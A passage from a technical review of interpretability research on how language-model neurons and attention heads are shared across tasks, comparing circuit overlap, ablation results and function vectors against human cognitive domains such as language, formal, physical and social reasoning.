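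Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and says that the percentages depend on what counts as one thing. That dependence is crucial to the question of human categories, because a neuron can be easy to understand without matching any category that people use. The history of the "diy" neuron makes sense, for example, but few people would put a letter pattern and home repairs in one category.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the companion study, reports that a neuron's role depends more on which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output than on the texts that activate it. Most of the neurons studied in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B had a single role or one far more important than the rest. The model is a mixture of experts, which sends each token to a few of many specialised MLP blocks. Setting the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in those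 blocks to zero raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%.

That figure may understate the size of circuits. In a reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) points out that the figure excludes a block that processes every token. With that block included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons. The reply also reports tests of 23 open models, with the same 2.9% limit on the rise in error. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. These neurons support prediction in general rather than one task, but the trend suggests that circuits for single prompts could be much larger in bigger models.

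In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a paper from Anthropic's fellows programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examine what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as the texts that activate it. They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

For example, a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" in two unrelated facts: the name of the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron mixes computer security with the Bible when judged by its inputs, but does one simple thing when judged by its output. An automated description of when the neuron activates does not mention "John".

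Any comparison of tasks based on such neurons will partly group prompts by their answers. A question about hacking tools and a question about the Bible will share this neuron if both answers are "John", while two questions about the Bible may not if their answers differ. This would also help explain why the neurons for the Mary-and-John task vary so much, since the right name changes from prompt to prompt.

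Neurons could have clear jobs and still get the low reuse scores that Li and Subramani report, because a neuron whose job is narrower than a task would be needed for only some examples of that task. An MLP block is too broad, because it contains thousands of neurons with different jobs and nearly every task needs some of them. Tasks as people define them seem to be broader than the job of one neuron but narrower than the combined jobs of an MLP block.

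### Editing a single ability

Some editing methods change particular weight matrices inside MLP blocks to remove one ability from a model, or correct one fact, without disturbing the rest. Li and Subramani warn that such an edit may affect other behaviours, because the same blocks support many tasks. They tested removing parts completely, which is much cruder than a small change to the weights, so their results show a risk but don't measure its size. They say the warning applies less to methods that change one direction in the model's activations, since these leave most of a block's output alone.

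Targeting neurons reduces the side effects but doesn't eliminate them. In Gemma-2-2B, disabling a task's own neuron circuit removed all of the accuracy on addition and 55–72% on the colour and science questions. Disabling another task's circuit still removed 26–31% of the accuracy on these tasks. An engineer would usually find it unacceptable to lose more than a quarter of the accuracy on an unrelated task, even though the circuits count as specific. And on the Mary-and-John task, removing the recurring neurons would leave the ability intact.

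Single facts raise similar difficulties. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, which generally represent related concepts. Some of these neurons may also be used for quite different facts, so disabling the "John" neuron to remove knowledge of a password cracker could weaken the model's answer about the Gospel of John.

It is also hard to tell whether an edit has worked. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the training methods seemed to hide the knowledge without removing it. A model can therefore fail a test on a subject and still contain the facts needed to pass.

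## Checking that a shared part does the same job

A part that two tasks share may respond to different information in each task or affect later parts differently. To check for such differences, researchers can compare what the part responds to in each task, compare what it writes to the residual stream, swap its activations between tasks, or predict how an intervention on it will affect later parts of the model.

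### What the part responds to

The easiest check is to see where a head attends, as Li and Subramani did for the heads that six tasks shared. But attention doesn't show which tokens supply most of what a head writes. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, gave small Pythia models prompts such as "3,5,A 1,2,B 4,5,A 2,3,B 6,3,", where the answer is A because the last two digits add up to more than 7. Some heads pushed towards the right letter and others, which Wang calls cancellers, pushed away from it. In 20 of 27 cases, most of what a canceller wrote came from the digits and letters, although its attention suggested a focus on formatting. Cancellers gave 15–29% of their attention to the comma and space before the answer, compared with 4–17% for the supporting heads.

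A more direct check is to change one piece of information and measure how far the head's output moves. Mohapatra and Bassett did this in Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B. Their prompts list three numbered facts about whether an arrow joins two points, then ask whether the arrow in Fact 1 is present. For each fact f, the head's response is

E(f) = average of ‖h(f present) − h(f absent)‖²

where h is the head's output at the end of the prompt.

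They then changed the task without changing the written question. On prompts about Fact 1, they added the average difference in activation between Fact 2 and Fact 1 prompts before layer 12. On prompts about Fact 2, they subtracted it. Both models switched to the other fact's answer on all 512 prompts where the two answers differed. Random changes of the same size left every answer unchanged.

The table shows E before and after the change for two heads in each model, with the written question still asking about Fact 1.

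| Head | Fact 1 | Fact 2 | Fact 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, layer 26 | 81.6 → 8.4 | 6.5 → 83.5 | 3.8 → 5.2 |
| Gemma, layer 32 | 16.4 → 0.1 | 0.2 → 16.7 | 0.1 → 0.1 |
| Qwen, layer 24 | 23.4 → 2.9 | 3.8 → 22.7 | 2.7 → 2.3 |
| Qwen, layer 32 | 63.4 → 2.1 | 1.6 → 66.3 | 1.1 → 1.9 |

Most other heads in the later layers switched too. On a scale where 1 means a head's response has moved entirely to the other fact, the median head in the last layers scored 0.93 in Gemma and 0.85 in Qwen.

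Whether these heads changed jobs depends on how their job is described. "Reports Fact 1" fits only before the change, but "reports the fact in question" fits before and after. The heads may also just pass on an answer that earlier parts of the model have already worked out, since a late head doing that would respond to whichever fact decides the answer. Each head in the table also contributes little on its own, as restoring any one of them to its original output undid less than 2% of the shift in the model's preference.

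### What the part writes

The study of what heads write about a task owes much to function vectors, which Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, found in models that learn a task from examples in the prompt. A prompt might list several words with their opposites and end with a new word. The researchers averaged each head's output over many such prompts, then inserted the average into prompts with shuffled answers, where the examples no longer showed what the task was. In GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, they kept the ten heads that did most to restore the right answer across tasks. The function vector for a task t is

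v(t) = Σₕ āₕ(t)

where āₕ(t) is the average output of head h on the task and the sum runs over the ten heads.

The same ten heads serve every task, but the vector differs from task to task. Adding each task's vector to prompts with no examples raised average accuracy on six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5%. The heads therefore have the same role in every task, which is to convey what the task is, but the content they convey changes. A table of overlaps would show only that the tasks use the same heads.

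Researchers often read such content with the logit lens, which converts an activation directly into scores for possible next tokens. The vector for naming capitals gives high scores to "Moscow", "Bangkok" and "Paris", and the one for antonyms to "lesser", "counterpart" and "negate". The vector for translating into French yields nonsense, although it works. Todd and colleagues built a new antonym vector that matched the original's scores for its top 100 tokens. The original made the model produce the right antonym 48.2% of the time, and the new one only 4.8%. Two outputs can therefore decode to the same words but have very different effects.

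*Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, a 2025 study, extended function vectors from examples to written instructions.

*Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* reports that an earlier study found that instructions rely on a mostly different set of heads. It looks for heads that serve both.

It defines a lexical task head as one whose output decodes to a description of the task. On "The capital city of Japan is", for example, such a head gives "cities", while other heads, called retrieval heads, give "Tokyo". A head qualifies only if its top ten tokens include at least one word from a prepared list on at least 10% of the prompts in one style. The 73% overlap between instructions and examples is for these heads, averaged across tasks in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

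One of them, head 25 in layer 16, appears in several tasks:

| Task | Prompt style | Decoded tokens include |
|---|---|---|
| Name a country's capital | Instruction | cities, towns |
| Name a country's capital | Examples | cities, towns |
| Name a product's maker | Instruction | companies, firms |
| Name the country a park is in | Instruction | countries, nations |
| Name a musician's instrument | Instruction | instruments |

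The output changes with the task but not with the style. Still, all five rows are consistent with a single broader job, indicating the kind of answer required.

They also found that similar tasks, such as recalling different kinds of facts, share many lexical task heads, while unrelated tasks often use different ones. This pattern follows partly from the word lists, so it is weaker support for human categories than it seems. The lists for locating parks and locating landmarks are nearly identical, so a head that writes "country" can count as a lexical task head for both tasks.

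Lexical task heads are also largely separate from the function vector heads in the same model. A model can apparently represent one task in two places and two forms, so comparing tasks may give different results depending on which form the researcher looks for.

A head's output can even help one task and hinder another. In Pythia-410M, Wang disabled six cancellers from one of the digit tasks, and accuracy on that task rose from 54.6% to 61.4%. Disabling the same six heads on antonyms lowered the right word's logit by 1.56, so they had been helping there. Wang disabled the heads by setting their outputs to zero. This can damage the model generally, but it made the right answers to questions about capitals slightly more likely. A bigger concern is that the model does only slightly better than guessing on the digit task, so its heads may have no consistent role there.

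An ablation test can also miss heads whose effects cancel out. In the same model, disabling the supporting heads lowered the preference for the right letter by 0.25, disabling the opposing heads raised it by 0.29, and disabling both groups together changed it very little. A researcher who tested only the combined set would conclude that the model didn't use those heads for the task.

### Swapping activations between tasks

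Decoded words are only a clue to what an output does, so the lexical task study also moved outputs between prompts. The researchers took prompts that don't indicate a task, such as "Japan:", and replaced the outputs of the lexical task heads with averages from three sources: instructions to name a capital, examples of countries with their capitals, and prompts about a related task, such as naming a currency. Averaging over many countries removes most of what is specific to one answer, such as "Tokyo".

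Head outputs from instructions and from examples improved accuracy on the capitals task by similar amounts. Head outputs from the related task did not have the same effect, even though the two tasks share some heads. Across 17 tasks, the heads accounted for between 10% and 90% of performance, so for some tasks they are only a small part of how the model represents the task.

The strength of the swapped signal also matters, because a swap that fails at one strength may work at another. When the researchers increased the output of heads that decode to "Python", the model switched from writing JavaScript to Python 90% of the time. A weaker signal did not cause this switch, and a stronger one made the model repeat the word "Python".

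A failed swap does not prove that a head has a different function in the two tasks, either. If the head's job is to specify the task, its outputs from a currency prompt should not help a model name capitals. A better test is whether they make the model name the currency. Todd and colleagues came closer to this test when they added the vector for capitals and GPT-J continued "When you think of Netherlands," with "you think of Amsterdam".

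Swaps and other interventions can also reveal a shared role that measuring overlap doesn't detect. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) examines how models reuse material from their prompts when asked about different relations. Searches on different relations found different sets of heads, but the sets repeatedly included a strong component that also worked for other relations, so low overlap is weak evidence that two tasks use separate mechanisms.

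### Predicting the effect on later parts

Mohapatra and Bassett also measured how a head affects the parts after it. They used five models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters: Gemma-2-9B, Qwen3-14B, Llama-3.1-8B and two versions of Falcon-H1. In each model, they chose three heads at increasing depths, H1 to H3, and a later point in the residual stream. This time the facts stayed the same, and the question switched between the path from A to C through B and the direct arrow.

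The influence of part i on a later part j is

I(i→j) = (zⱼ⁺ − zⱼ⁻) / 4

Here zⱼ⁺ and zⱼ⁻ are the activations of part j along a fixed direction after the researchers shift part i by +2 and −2 standard deviations, respectively. Dividing by 4 gives the effect per standard deviation.

In Falcon-H1-1.5B, asking about the direct arrow instead of the path changed H1's influence on H2 from −0.0145 to 0.0010. H1's influence on H3 rose from 0.0107 to 0.0238, but its influence on the later point in the residual stream fell from 0.0446 to 0.0346. A single measure of how active H1 is would not show this redistribution.

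The researchers compared these changes with changes in importance. They define a part's importance as how much the model's preference for the right answer drops when they replace the part's activation with its average. They measured each change between tasks as an angle. In the four models they compared, the angle for the pattern of influence was larger than the angle for the pattern of importance, by 0.8° to 30.2°.

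This comparison is less informative than it looks because the point in the residual stream is so much more important than the three heads that it almost fixes the direction of the importance pattern. With the heads alone, influence changed more than importance in two models and less in the other two, and none of the differences was statistically clear. The study shows that influence depends on the task, but not that it generally changes more than importance.

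If a head's role really depends on the task, knowing the task should help to predict its effects. In Gemma and Qwen, the researchers nudged H2 in two directions and summarised the response of H3 as a matrix M. They did this both with and without the added activations that switch the model from one fact to the other. They then changed H2 in a new way, by giving it the output it would have if one fact were different, and predicted the change in H3 as

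ŷ = M d

where d is the change in H2.

In Gemma, the matrix for the model's current task had 53.6% less squared error than the average of the two matrices, but in Qwen it had only 5.0% less. Compared with predicting no change in H3, it removed about 82% of the error in Gemma and 19% in Qwen, so most of the change in Qwen's H3 remains unexplained. The method also needs new measurements on every prompt, so it doesn't yet predict what a head will do on a prompt that hasn't been measured.

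A further experiment kept the change in H2 the same and varied only its context. The researchers fine-tuned Gemma and Qwen on questions about the arrows, including whether two arrows were both present. They then changed H2 as it normally changes when the first arrow appears, which should affect the answer only if the second arrow is present. When the second arrow was present, the squared response in H3 was 1.40 times as large in Gemma and 1.53 times as large in Qwen as when it was absent. Identical outputs can therefore have different effects. In Gemma, however, the increase exceeded that from random changes for only one of the two arrows.

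The lexical task study tested a more specific prediction. If lexical task heads signal to retrieval heads which fact to recall, then strengthening the lexical task heads should improve the retrieval heads' output. When they were strengthened, more retrieval heads produced the right answer, and each contributed more to it. To show that a lexical task head has the same role in two tasks, a researcher would need to make such a prediction from one task and test it on the other, as Merullo and colleagues did with coloured objects.

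### Symbols, reports and a shared yes or no

In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen tested whether heads found with meaningless symbols also matter for a task in ordinary language. The symbolic prompts contain 200 Bs and Cs in varying proportions and ask the model to answer "yes" or "no", though neither answer is correct. The researchers looked for heads responsible for the change in the model's preference between prompts with 150 Bs and 50 Cs and prompts with 50 Bs and 150 Cs.

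In the language task, the model gets sixteen reports, such as "the item is open" or "the item is not closed", and has to determine whether more of them support one state than the other. Each state word appears equally often, so counting words is not enough. Pythia-410M answered 77.2% of the questions correctly.

Disabling eight heads chosen only on the symbols lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points. Disabling eight chosen on the language task lowered it by 15.2 points, and random heads from the same layers by 0.8. The researchers also calculated a transfer ratio from a score Q, which combines how much of the effect of the evidence disappears when they disable the heads with how much they can reproduce by patching them:

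(Q(symbols) − Q(random)) / (Q(language) − Q(random)) = (0.446 − 0.066) / (0.750 − 0.066) ≈ 0.56

By this measure, the symbolic heads had a little over half the effect of the language heads, above the random level. The two sets shared roughly three or four of their eight heads (a Jaccard index of 0.296). Separate experiments gave average ratios of 0.52 in Pythia-410M, 0.56 in Pythia-1B and 0.44 in GPT-2.

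People might describe both tasks as weighing evidence, and the heads could do that in both. But the researchers warn that the tasks also have the same answers, so the heads may only help to write "yes" or "no". The problem of shared answer formats therefore affects this intervention as well as counts of shared parts.

Another of their experiments suggests that the answer words matter. They chose heads using symbolic prompts with the answers "various" and "successful", then changed the answers but kept the same heads. Disabling those heads removed 77% of the effect of the symbol counts when the answers were "yes" and "no", but only 38% when they were "cat" and "dog". Disabling heads chosen separately for each pair removed 81% and 64%, respectively.

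The patching results don't settle whether the shared heads do the same job, because the researchers took the replacement activations from other language prompts. They tested whether the same heads matter in both tasks, but not whether an output from the symbolic task would work in the language task. They also intervened only at the last position in the prompt, where a model may both gather information from the reports and prepare its answer.

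A useful control would be to choose eight heads using an unrelated yes/no task, such as judging whether a word is a noun, and disable them while the model judges the reports. If accuracy still fell by about eight points, a shared way of answering would be enough to explain the transfer.

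## Comparing circuits with four domains of human cognition

Researchers can test whether circuit sharing follows human categories without knowing what the shared parts do. The strongest evidence that it does comes from Han and colleagues, who compared circuits for 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. They studied six open models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, far more than the models in most circuit studies.

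Each task consists of paired prompts. The table gives an example from each domain, slightly shortened.

| Domain | Original prompt | Answer | Alternative prompt | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Some customers know these | men | Some customers know this | man |
| Formal reasoning | 132 - 129 = | 3 | 130 - 129 = | 1 |
| Physical reasoning | A flashlight pointed at rough charcoal | absorbs | A flashlight pointed at a shiny steel blade | reflects |
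| Social reasoning | Ali just won the competition. How does Ali feel? | joyful | Ali just lost the competition. How does Ali feel? | sad |

For each model, the researchers kept only the pairs on which it got both answers right. They dropped a task for that model if it did so on fewer than 60% of pairs, where guessing would give 25%. Qwen2.5-72B met the threshold on all 46 tasks and OLMo-2-32B on 35. The researchers used attribution patching to score every MLP neuron at the last position of the prompt, and summed each neuron's scores over all the pairs in a task. A task's circuit is the top 0.1% of neurons by total score, which is 1,311 neurons in the smallest model and 2,523 in the largest.

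### How much the circuits overlap

Two circuits from the same domain have an average Jaccard index of 12.9%, compared with 3.0% for two circuits from different domains. All the circuits in a model are the same size, so the index J converts easily into the share s of each circuit that also belongs to the other:

s = 2J / (1 + J)

This gives about 23% within domains and 6% across them. With circuits of 1,311 neurons, a typical pair shares about 300 neurons if both circuits come from the same domain and about 76 if they come from different domains. Random circuits would share about one, a J of about 0.05%.

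Overlap across domains is therefore about 60 times the chance level. This multiple is somewhat inflated because the important neurons for all four domains are mostly in the middle and later layers, though the language circuits also have many in the early layers. But even if every circuit came from the same tenth of the model, J would be only about 0.5% by chance. Tasks from different domains do share some neurons, perhaps ones that help with any short answer, while tasks in the same domain share less than a quarter of their circuits. The figures suggest that tasks have a strong tendency to share neurons within domains, but not that the four domains are separate modules.

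When Han and colleagues shuffled the domain labels 10,000 times, the real difference was far larger than chance would produce, both on average and in each model separately. The ranking of task pairs by overlap is also similar across models. The average rank correlation between models is 0.70 (Kendall's τ), which means that two pairs of tasks rank in the same order in two models about 85% of the time.

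Formal reasoning has 20 of the 46 tasks, so it accounts for 190 of the 290 pairs within domains. Nine of its tasks are arithmetic, and some differ only in whether a sum uses digits or words, or has two numbers or three. Such similar tasks would be expected to share neurons. But the average overlap within domains is 10.4% even without formal reasoning, so these tasks don't produce the result on their own.

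Comparing different types of task within one domain is more interesting. Han and colleagues report that mathematics and code share substantially more neurons than mathematics and physical reasoning do. We would expect this from the brain evidence, because code and mathematics both engage the multiple demand network.

### Recovering the domains by clustering

Han and colleagues also had an algorithm sort the tasks by their overlaps alone. It linked each task to the five it overlapped with most, merged similar tasks step by step, and stopped at four groups. To compare these groups with the four domains, the researchers used the adjusted Rand index:

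ARI = (n − e) / (m − e)

Here n is the number of task pairs that both groupings put together, e is the number expected by chance, and m is the number of pairs each grouping puts together, averaged over the two groupings. The index is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

The index was 0.78, a score that could come from only a few misplaced tasks. Suppose the algorithm had reproduced the domains exactly, except that it put four physical tasks with the formal ones. Its groups would contain 350 pairs of tasks, and 270 of these pairs would also share a domain. Chance would give about 98, so the index would be (270 − 98) / (320 − 98), or 0.77.

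The researchers set the algorithm to stop at four groups, so the result doesn't show that the tasks naturally fall into four. A finer division might have separated arithmetic from logic, as the six-domain scheme described earlier does. The comparison with random labels is also a weak test, because sorting the tasks by prompt format or type of answer would probably fit the overlaps better than random labels too. Comparing the four domains with groupings like these would be a harder test.

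Many of the domain labels are untested hypotheses about the brain, so a match with them is only indirect evidence of a match with brain networks. Han and colleagues suggest that the models could help to test the labels. For example, if a new task's circuit overlaps mostly with the circuits for social reasoning, researchers could predict that the task will engage the theory of mind network and check this with brain scans.

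By contrast, Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, found that clusters of skills in language models did not match cognitive categories such as memory, executive function, language and social cognition. They studied three related models of about seven billion parameters each (Llama, Llama-Chat and Vicuna). They asked ChatGPT 3.5 which skills, such as planning or working memory, were needed for questions from 174 multiple-choice datasets. For each dataset, they removed less important weights from each model and recorded how much of each weight matrix remained. They used these measurements to link skills to weight matrices and then cluster the skills. The result was the same however many weights they removed.

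This is weak evidence against Han and colleagues. If ChatGPT assigns two skills to the same datasets, the skills will look similar whatever happens inside the model. Whole weight matrices are also coarse units that many tasks are likely to share, like the MLP blocks in component circuits. In a more direct test, Bhandari and colleagues trained only the matrices linked to a group of skills, but accuracy was not clearly better than when they trained the same number of randomly chosen matrices.

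### Disabling one task's neurons during another

To test whether the shared neurons matter, Han and colleagues disabled the circuit for one task while the model performed another. They did this for all 2,070 ordered pairs of tasks, using paired-prompt ablation. For example, while the model answers a question about Ali's victory, they might give the neurons that matter for buoyancy the activations those neurons would have if Ali had lost. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks were from the same domain, and by 2.5 points when they were from different domains.

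The table gives the results by domain. In the last two columns, the researchers disabled circuits from the domain named in that row.

| Domain | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Fall on other tasks in the domain | Fall on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Formal reasoning | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
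| Physical reasoning | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

Language is the most clearly separate domain. Disabling its circuits did over 40 times as much damage within the domain as outside it. Formal reasoning strongly influences the headline figure because it has the biggest effect and about two thirds of the pairs. The average fall within a domain is about 14 points across the other three domains.

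The evidence is weakest for social reasoning. Disabling social circuits hurt other social tasks about four times as much as it hurt tasks in other domains, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.074). Social tasks lost 7.9 points when other social circuits were disabled and 3.7 points when circuits from other domains were disabled, but this difference was not significant either (p = 0.146). Han and colleagues reply that both differences are in the expected direction and that the relative effect is similar to that in other domains. This is reasonable, and the overlap result for social reasoning is significant, but the causal evidence for a separate social domain is still weak.

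The size of the effects also depends on the kind of ablation. The researchers repeated the experiment with mean and zero ablation in one model, Qwen2.5-32B. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell on other tasks in the same domain.

| Domain | Paired-prompt ablation | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 | 6.2 | 8.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 | 8.0 | 6.2 |
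| Physical reasoning | 14.9 | 1.8 | 3.7 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 | 1.9 | 1.5 |

Disabling these circuits with mean or zero ablation lowered accuracy in other domains by only 0.6 or 0.7 points, so the contrast between domains remains. Under these methods, the social results were significant in both directions, although the drops in accuracy were small. Han and colleagues expected paired-prompt ablation to have larger effects because it gives the model misleading information instead of just removing it.

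The headline fall of 32.9 points shows that a shared set of neurons can push the model towards the wrong answer. But the model lost only 8 points when those neurons carried no useful signal, so the larger fall doesn't show how much the model needs them. Other neurons may carry enough of the same information to make up for their loss.

As an example of a longer answer, the researchers also asked Qwen2.5-32B how a rubber band left in a hot car would differ from one kept at room temperature. After they disabled language neurons, the model reached the right physical conclusions but made grammatical errors. After they disabled physical-reasoning neurons, it wrote well-formed sentences but got the physics wrong. This example covers only one question, and they disabled 5% of the model's neurons instead of 0.1% to make the effects visible.

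### Similar prompts within a domain

Tasks in the same domain often look alike, and that alone might give them similar circuits. Seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template, which consists of a question about the physical outcome in several contexts, two examples with their answers, and a new case. The examples for brightness include one object that absorbs light and one that reflects it. A model could perform all seven tasks partly by finding the example that best resembles the new case and copying its label. People would call that matching examples, and it isn't specific to physics. Pairs among these seven tasks make up 21 of the 36 pairs within physical reasoning.

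Three of the nine social tasks, those on emotions, appropriate behaviour and morality, also give two examples. If the format matters, their circuits should resemble those of the physical tasks, which would make the domains look less distinct. Physical reasoning does have the highest overlap with other domains, at 4.7%, though there could be other reasons. A direct test would be to check whether the circuit for moral judgement overlaps more with the circuit for buoyancy or with the circuits for social tasks that have no examples.

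Han and colleagues tested the broader possibility that the overlaps only reflect similar wording or meaning. They measured prompt similarity in four ways and clustered the tasks by each measure. They also used regression to estimate how much more two tasks from the same domain overlap than their prompt similarity would predict. The last column gives this estimate in standard deviations of overlap.

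| Basis for comparing tasks | ARI with the four domains | Domain effect after controlling for this similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Shared neurons | 0.78 | – |
| Sentence embeddings (SBERT) | 0.39 | 0.14 |
| Word vectors (GloVe) | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| Weighted word counts (TF-IDF) | 0.12 | 0.38 |
| Qwen2.5-32B input embeddings | 0.04 | 0.42 |

None of the measures recovers the domains nearly as well as the shared neurons do, and the domain effect remains significant in every case.

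Controlling for sentence embeddings is the hardest test, because they represent the meaning of a whole prompt rather than a collection of words. Before any control, the gap between pairs within and across domains is at least 0.68 standard deviations in each model, but the domain effect is 0.14 standard deviations after controlling for sentence embeddings. Much of the apparent effect of domain could therefore be due to the prompts' meaning.

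But controlling for meaning may also remove part of the domain effect itself. Questions that require reasoning about feelings naturally mention people and events that cause feelings, so their prompts are similar because they belong to the same domain. The true domain effect may therefore be larger than 0.14, but this analysis cannot show how much larger.

### Models that cannot do the tasks

If the prompts alone produced the grouping, it should also appear in a model that can't do the tasks. Han and colleagues therefore repeated the overlap analysis on GPT-2 small, using all 46 tasks. GPT-2 got both answers right on 77% of the language pairs, but only 3% of the formal pairs, 5% of the physical pairs and 9% of the social pairs. The last three figures are far below the 25% chance level because GPT-2 usually preferred the same answer to both prompts.

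Overlap within domains was still 2.67 times the overlap across them, compared with 3.5 to 5.9 times in the large models. Without the language tasks, the ratio fell to 1.57 and was barely significant. The researchers conclude that the grouping depends on a model's ability to do the tasks and is not a product of the data or the method.

The control shows that the method doesn't find four clear domains in every model. But the researchers overstate the difference when they call GPT-2's effect an order of magnitude weaker than that of any large model. The gap between within-domain and cross-domain pairs was 0.37 standard deviations in GPT-2, about half the smallest value among the large models. Also, when they left out the language tasks, they compared GPT-2 on three domains with the large models on all four.

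GPT-2 also differs from the large models in ways other than reasoning ability. The top 0.1% of its neurons is only about 37 neurons, so its overlaps will be noisy. Attribution patching relies on the model detecting the difference between two prompts, and a model that gives the same answer to both has not detected it. Another model might detect the difference and copy the label of the nearest example without reasoning about physics. GPT-2's failure on these tasks is weak evidence about what circuits such a model would have.

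Li and Li (2026), in *Pre-carved Niches*, later trained a model with 410 million parameters and used the same localisation method to find circuits at every step, from the very start of training. Their 14 tasks were based on those of Han and colleagues. Each circuit contained the top 1% of neurons, so random circuits would share 1% of their neurons.

Two of the tasks test whether the model chooses a singular noun after "that" and a plural noun after "those". One uses regular nouns, such as "boy" and "boys", and the other uses irregular ones, such as "axis" and "axes". Before training, when the model's weights were still random, the circuits for these two tasks already shared 15.3% of their neurons. The circuit for a third version, where an adjective comes before the noun, shared only about 3% with either of the others.

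Overlap between very similar tasks can therefore exist before a model has learned anything. One likely reason is that the method scores neurons at the last word of the prompt. In the first two tasks, one prompt in each pair ends in "that" and the other in "those", while in the third task both end in the same adjective. But Li and Li found that inserting a random word before the noun did not have the same effect as inserting an adjective, and they did not determine the cause.

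How much tasks share neurons still depends heavily on training. After 85 steps, the first two tasks shared 54% of their neurons. The four physical tasks, which the model had barely begun to learn, showed almost no grouping: their overlap with each other was only about 1.02 times the overlap across domains. This fits the claim that a domain emerges only once a model learns its tasks. But the evidence comes from two training runs of one small model, which never learned the physical tasks, so the study couldn't show whether a physical domain would form.

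Li and Li also found that, in artificial versions of the tasks, changing the answer word replaced about 85% of the neurons in a circuit. They caution that the size of this effect does not carry over to the real tasks. Still, it points to a gap in the controls of Han and colleagues, who compared the meanings of the prompts but not the answers. Arithmetic tasks have numbers as answers and grammar tasks have word forms, so tasks in the same category can share neurons just because their answers are alike.

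Similar answers probably do not explain the whole grouping, because the answers to formal reasoning tasks include digits, numbers in words, "yes" and "no", logical formulas, and words such as "apple" that a piece of code returns. If these tasks still cluster together, they must share more than the type of answer. Measuring the circuit overlap between tasks in the same domain whose answers have nothing in common would help test this.

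### Why other work finds almost no shared neurons

Li and Subramani found almost no overlap between neuron circuits, except between two sets of science questions. Han and colleagues found an overlap of 12.9% within domains, but much of the difference comes from the choice of tasks. Only one pair of Li and Subramani's six tasks, addition and Boolean logic, clearly falls within one of Han and colleagues' domains. Most of the other pairs combine very different tasks, and Han and colleagues also report low overlap, averaging 3.0%, for pairs from different domains.

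The circuits for addition and Boolean logic seem to overlap little. Li and Subramani's EAP-IG counts put their Jaccard index at no more than about 3% to 13%, depending on the model. Han and colleagues' average for formal reasoning is higher, at 14.2%, but it includes many pairs of nearly identical arithmetic tasks, so even this result doesn't clearly contradict theirs.

The studies also choose neurons differently. Han and colleagues add up a neuron's scores over a whole task, so a neuron can enter the circuit if it matters a lot on just a few prompts. Li and Subramani require a neuron to be among the top 10% on at least half of the prompts. Suppose one neuron matters only for sums that end in 5 and another only for sums that end in 7. Both could enter the circuit under the first rule, but neither could under the second. If several arithmetic tasks use these neurons, only the first rule will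 detect the sharing. The second rule also produces circuits of very unequal size, which keeps the Jaccard index low.

A domain can therefore have its own pool of neurons even if each prompt uses a different subset. The studies also differ in model size, and the grouping could be stronger in models of 24 billion parameters or more than in Li and Subramani's models of two to four billion.

The number of neurons in the circuits also affects how distinct the domains look. The table shows Han and colleagues' results at four cut-offs, with the chance level added.

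| Cut-off | J within domains | J across domains | Ratio | J by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 5.4 | 0.03% |
| Top 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 4.3 | 0.05% |
| Top 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 2.1 | 0.5% |
| Top 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 1.4 | 2.6% |

Han and colleagues say the ratio falls as circuits grow partly because some decline is mathematically inevitable and partly because domain-specific neurons are concentrated at the top of the ranking. The second reason seems more important. Even after subtracting the chance level, the ratio at 5% is only about 1.5. Ablation follows the same pattern in Qwen2.5-32B, where disabling the top 5% of neurons cut accuracy by 43 points within a domain and by about 17 points in other domains. The highest-scoring neurons are fairly domain-specific, while the much larger number that contribute a little are mostly shared.

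Neurons may not be the best unit for drawing these boundaries, though. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) looked for separate groups of directions, called subspaces, in networks whose neurons take part in several functions. They trained small recurrent networks on 11 cognitive tasks and tried to disable one task without harming another. In one type of network, removing neurons could not separate a task about responding in the opposite direction from one about comparing two stimuli, and the score for selective damage was 0.00. Removing subspaces instead raised the score to as much as 0.47.

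Saha and colleagues also report that grammar and meaning occupy separable subspaces in language models, even though the same neurons contribute to both. Their test was less direct, because they checked whether sentences close together in a subspace had similar grammar or similar meaning, rather than disabling the subspaces. If reasoning domains are organised in the same way, a neuron counted as shared between physical and social reasoning could carry a separate signal for each, and the 6% overlap across domains would overstate how much the domains have in common.

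## Language against arithmetic and reasoning

Language was the most clearly separate domain in the 46-task comparison by Han and colleagues. Other researchers have studied this boundary more closely, asking whether knowledge of language in models is separate from the abilities people exercise through it.

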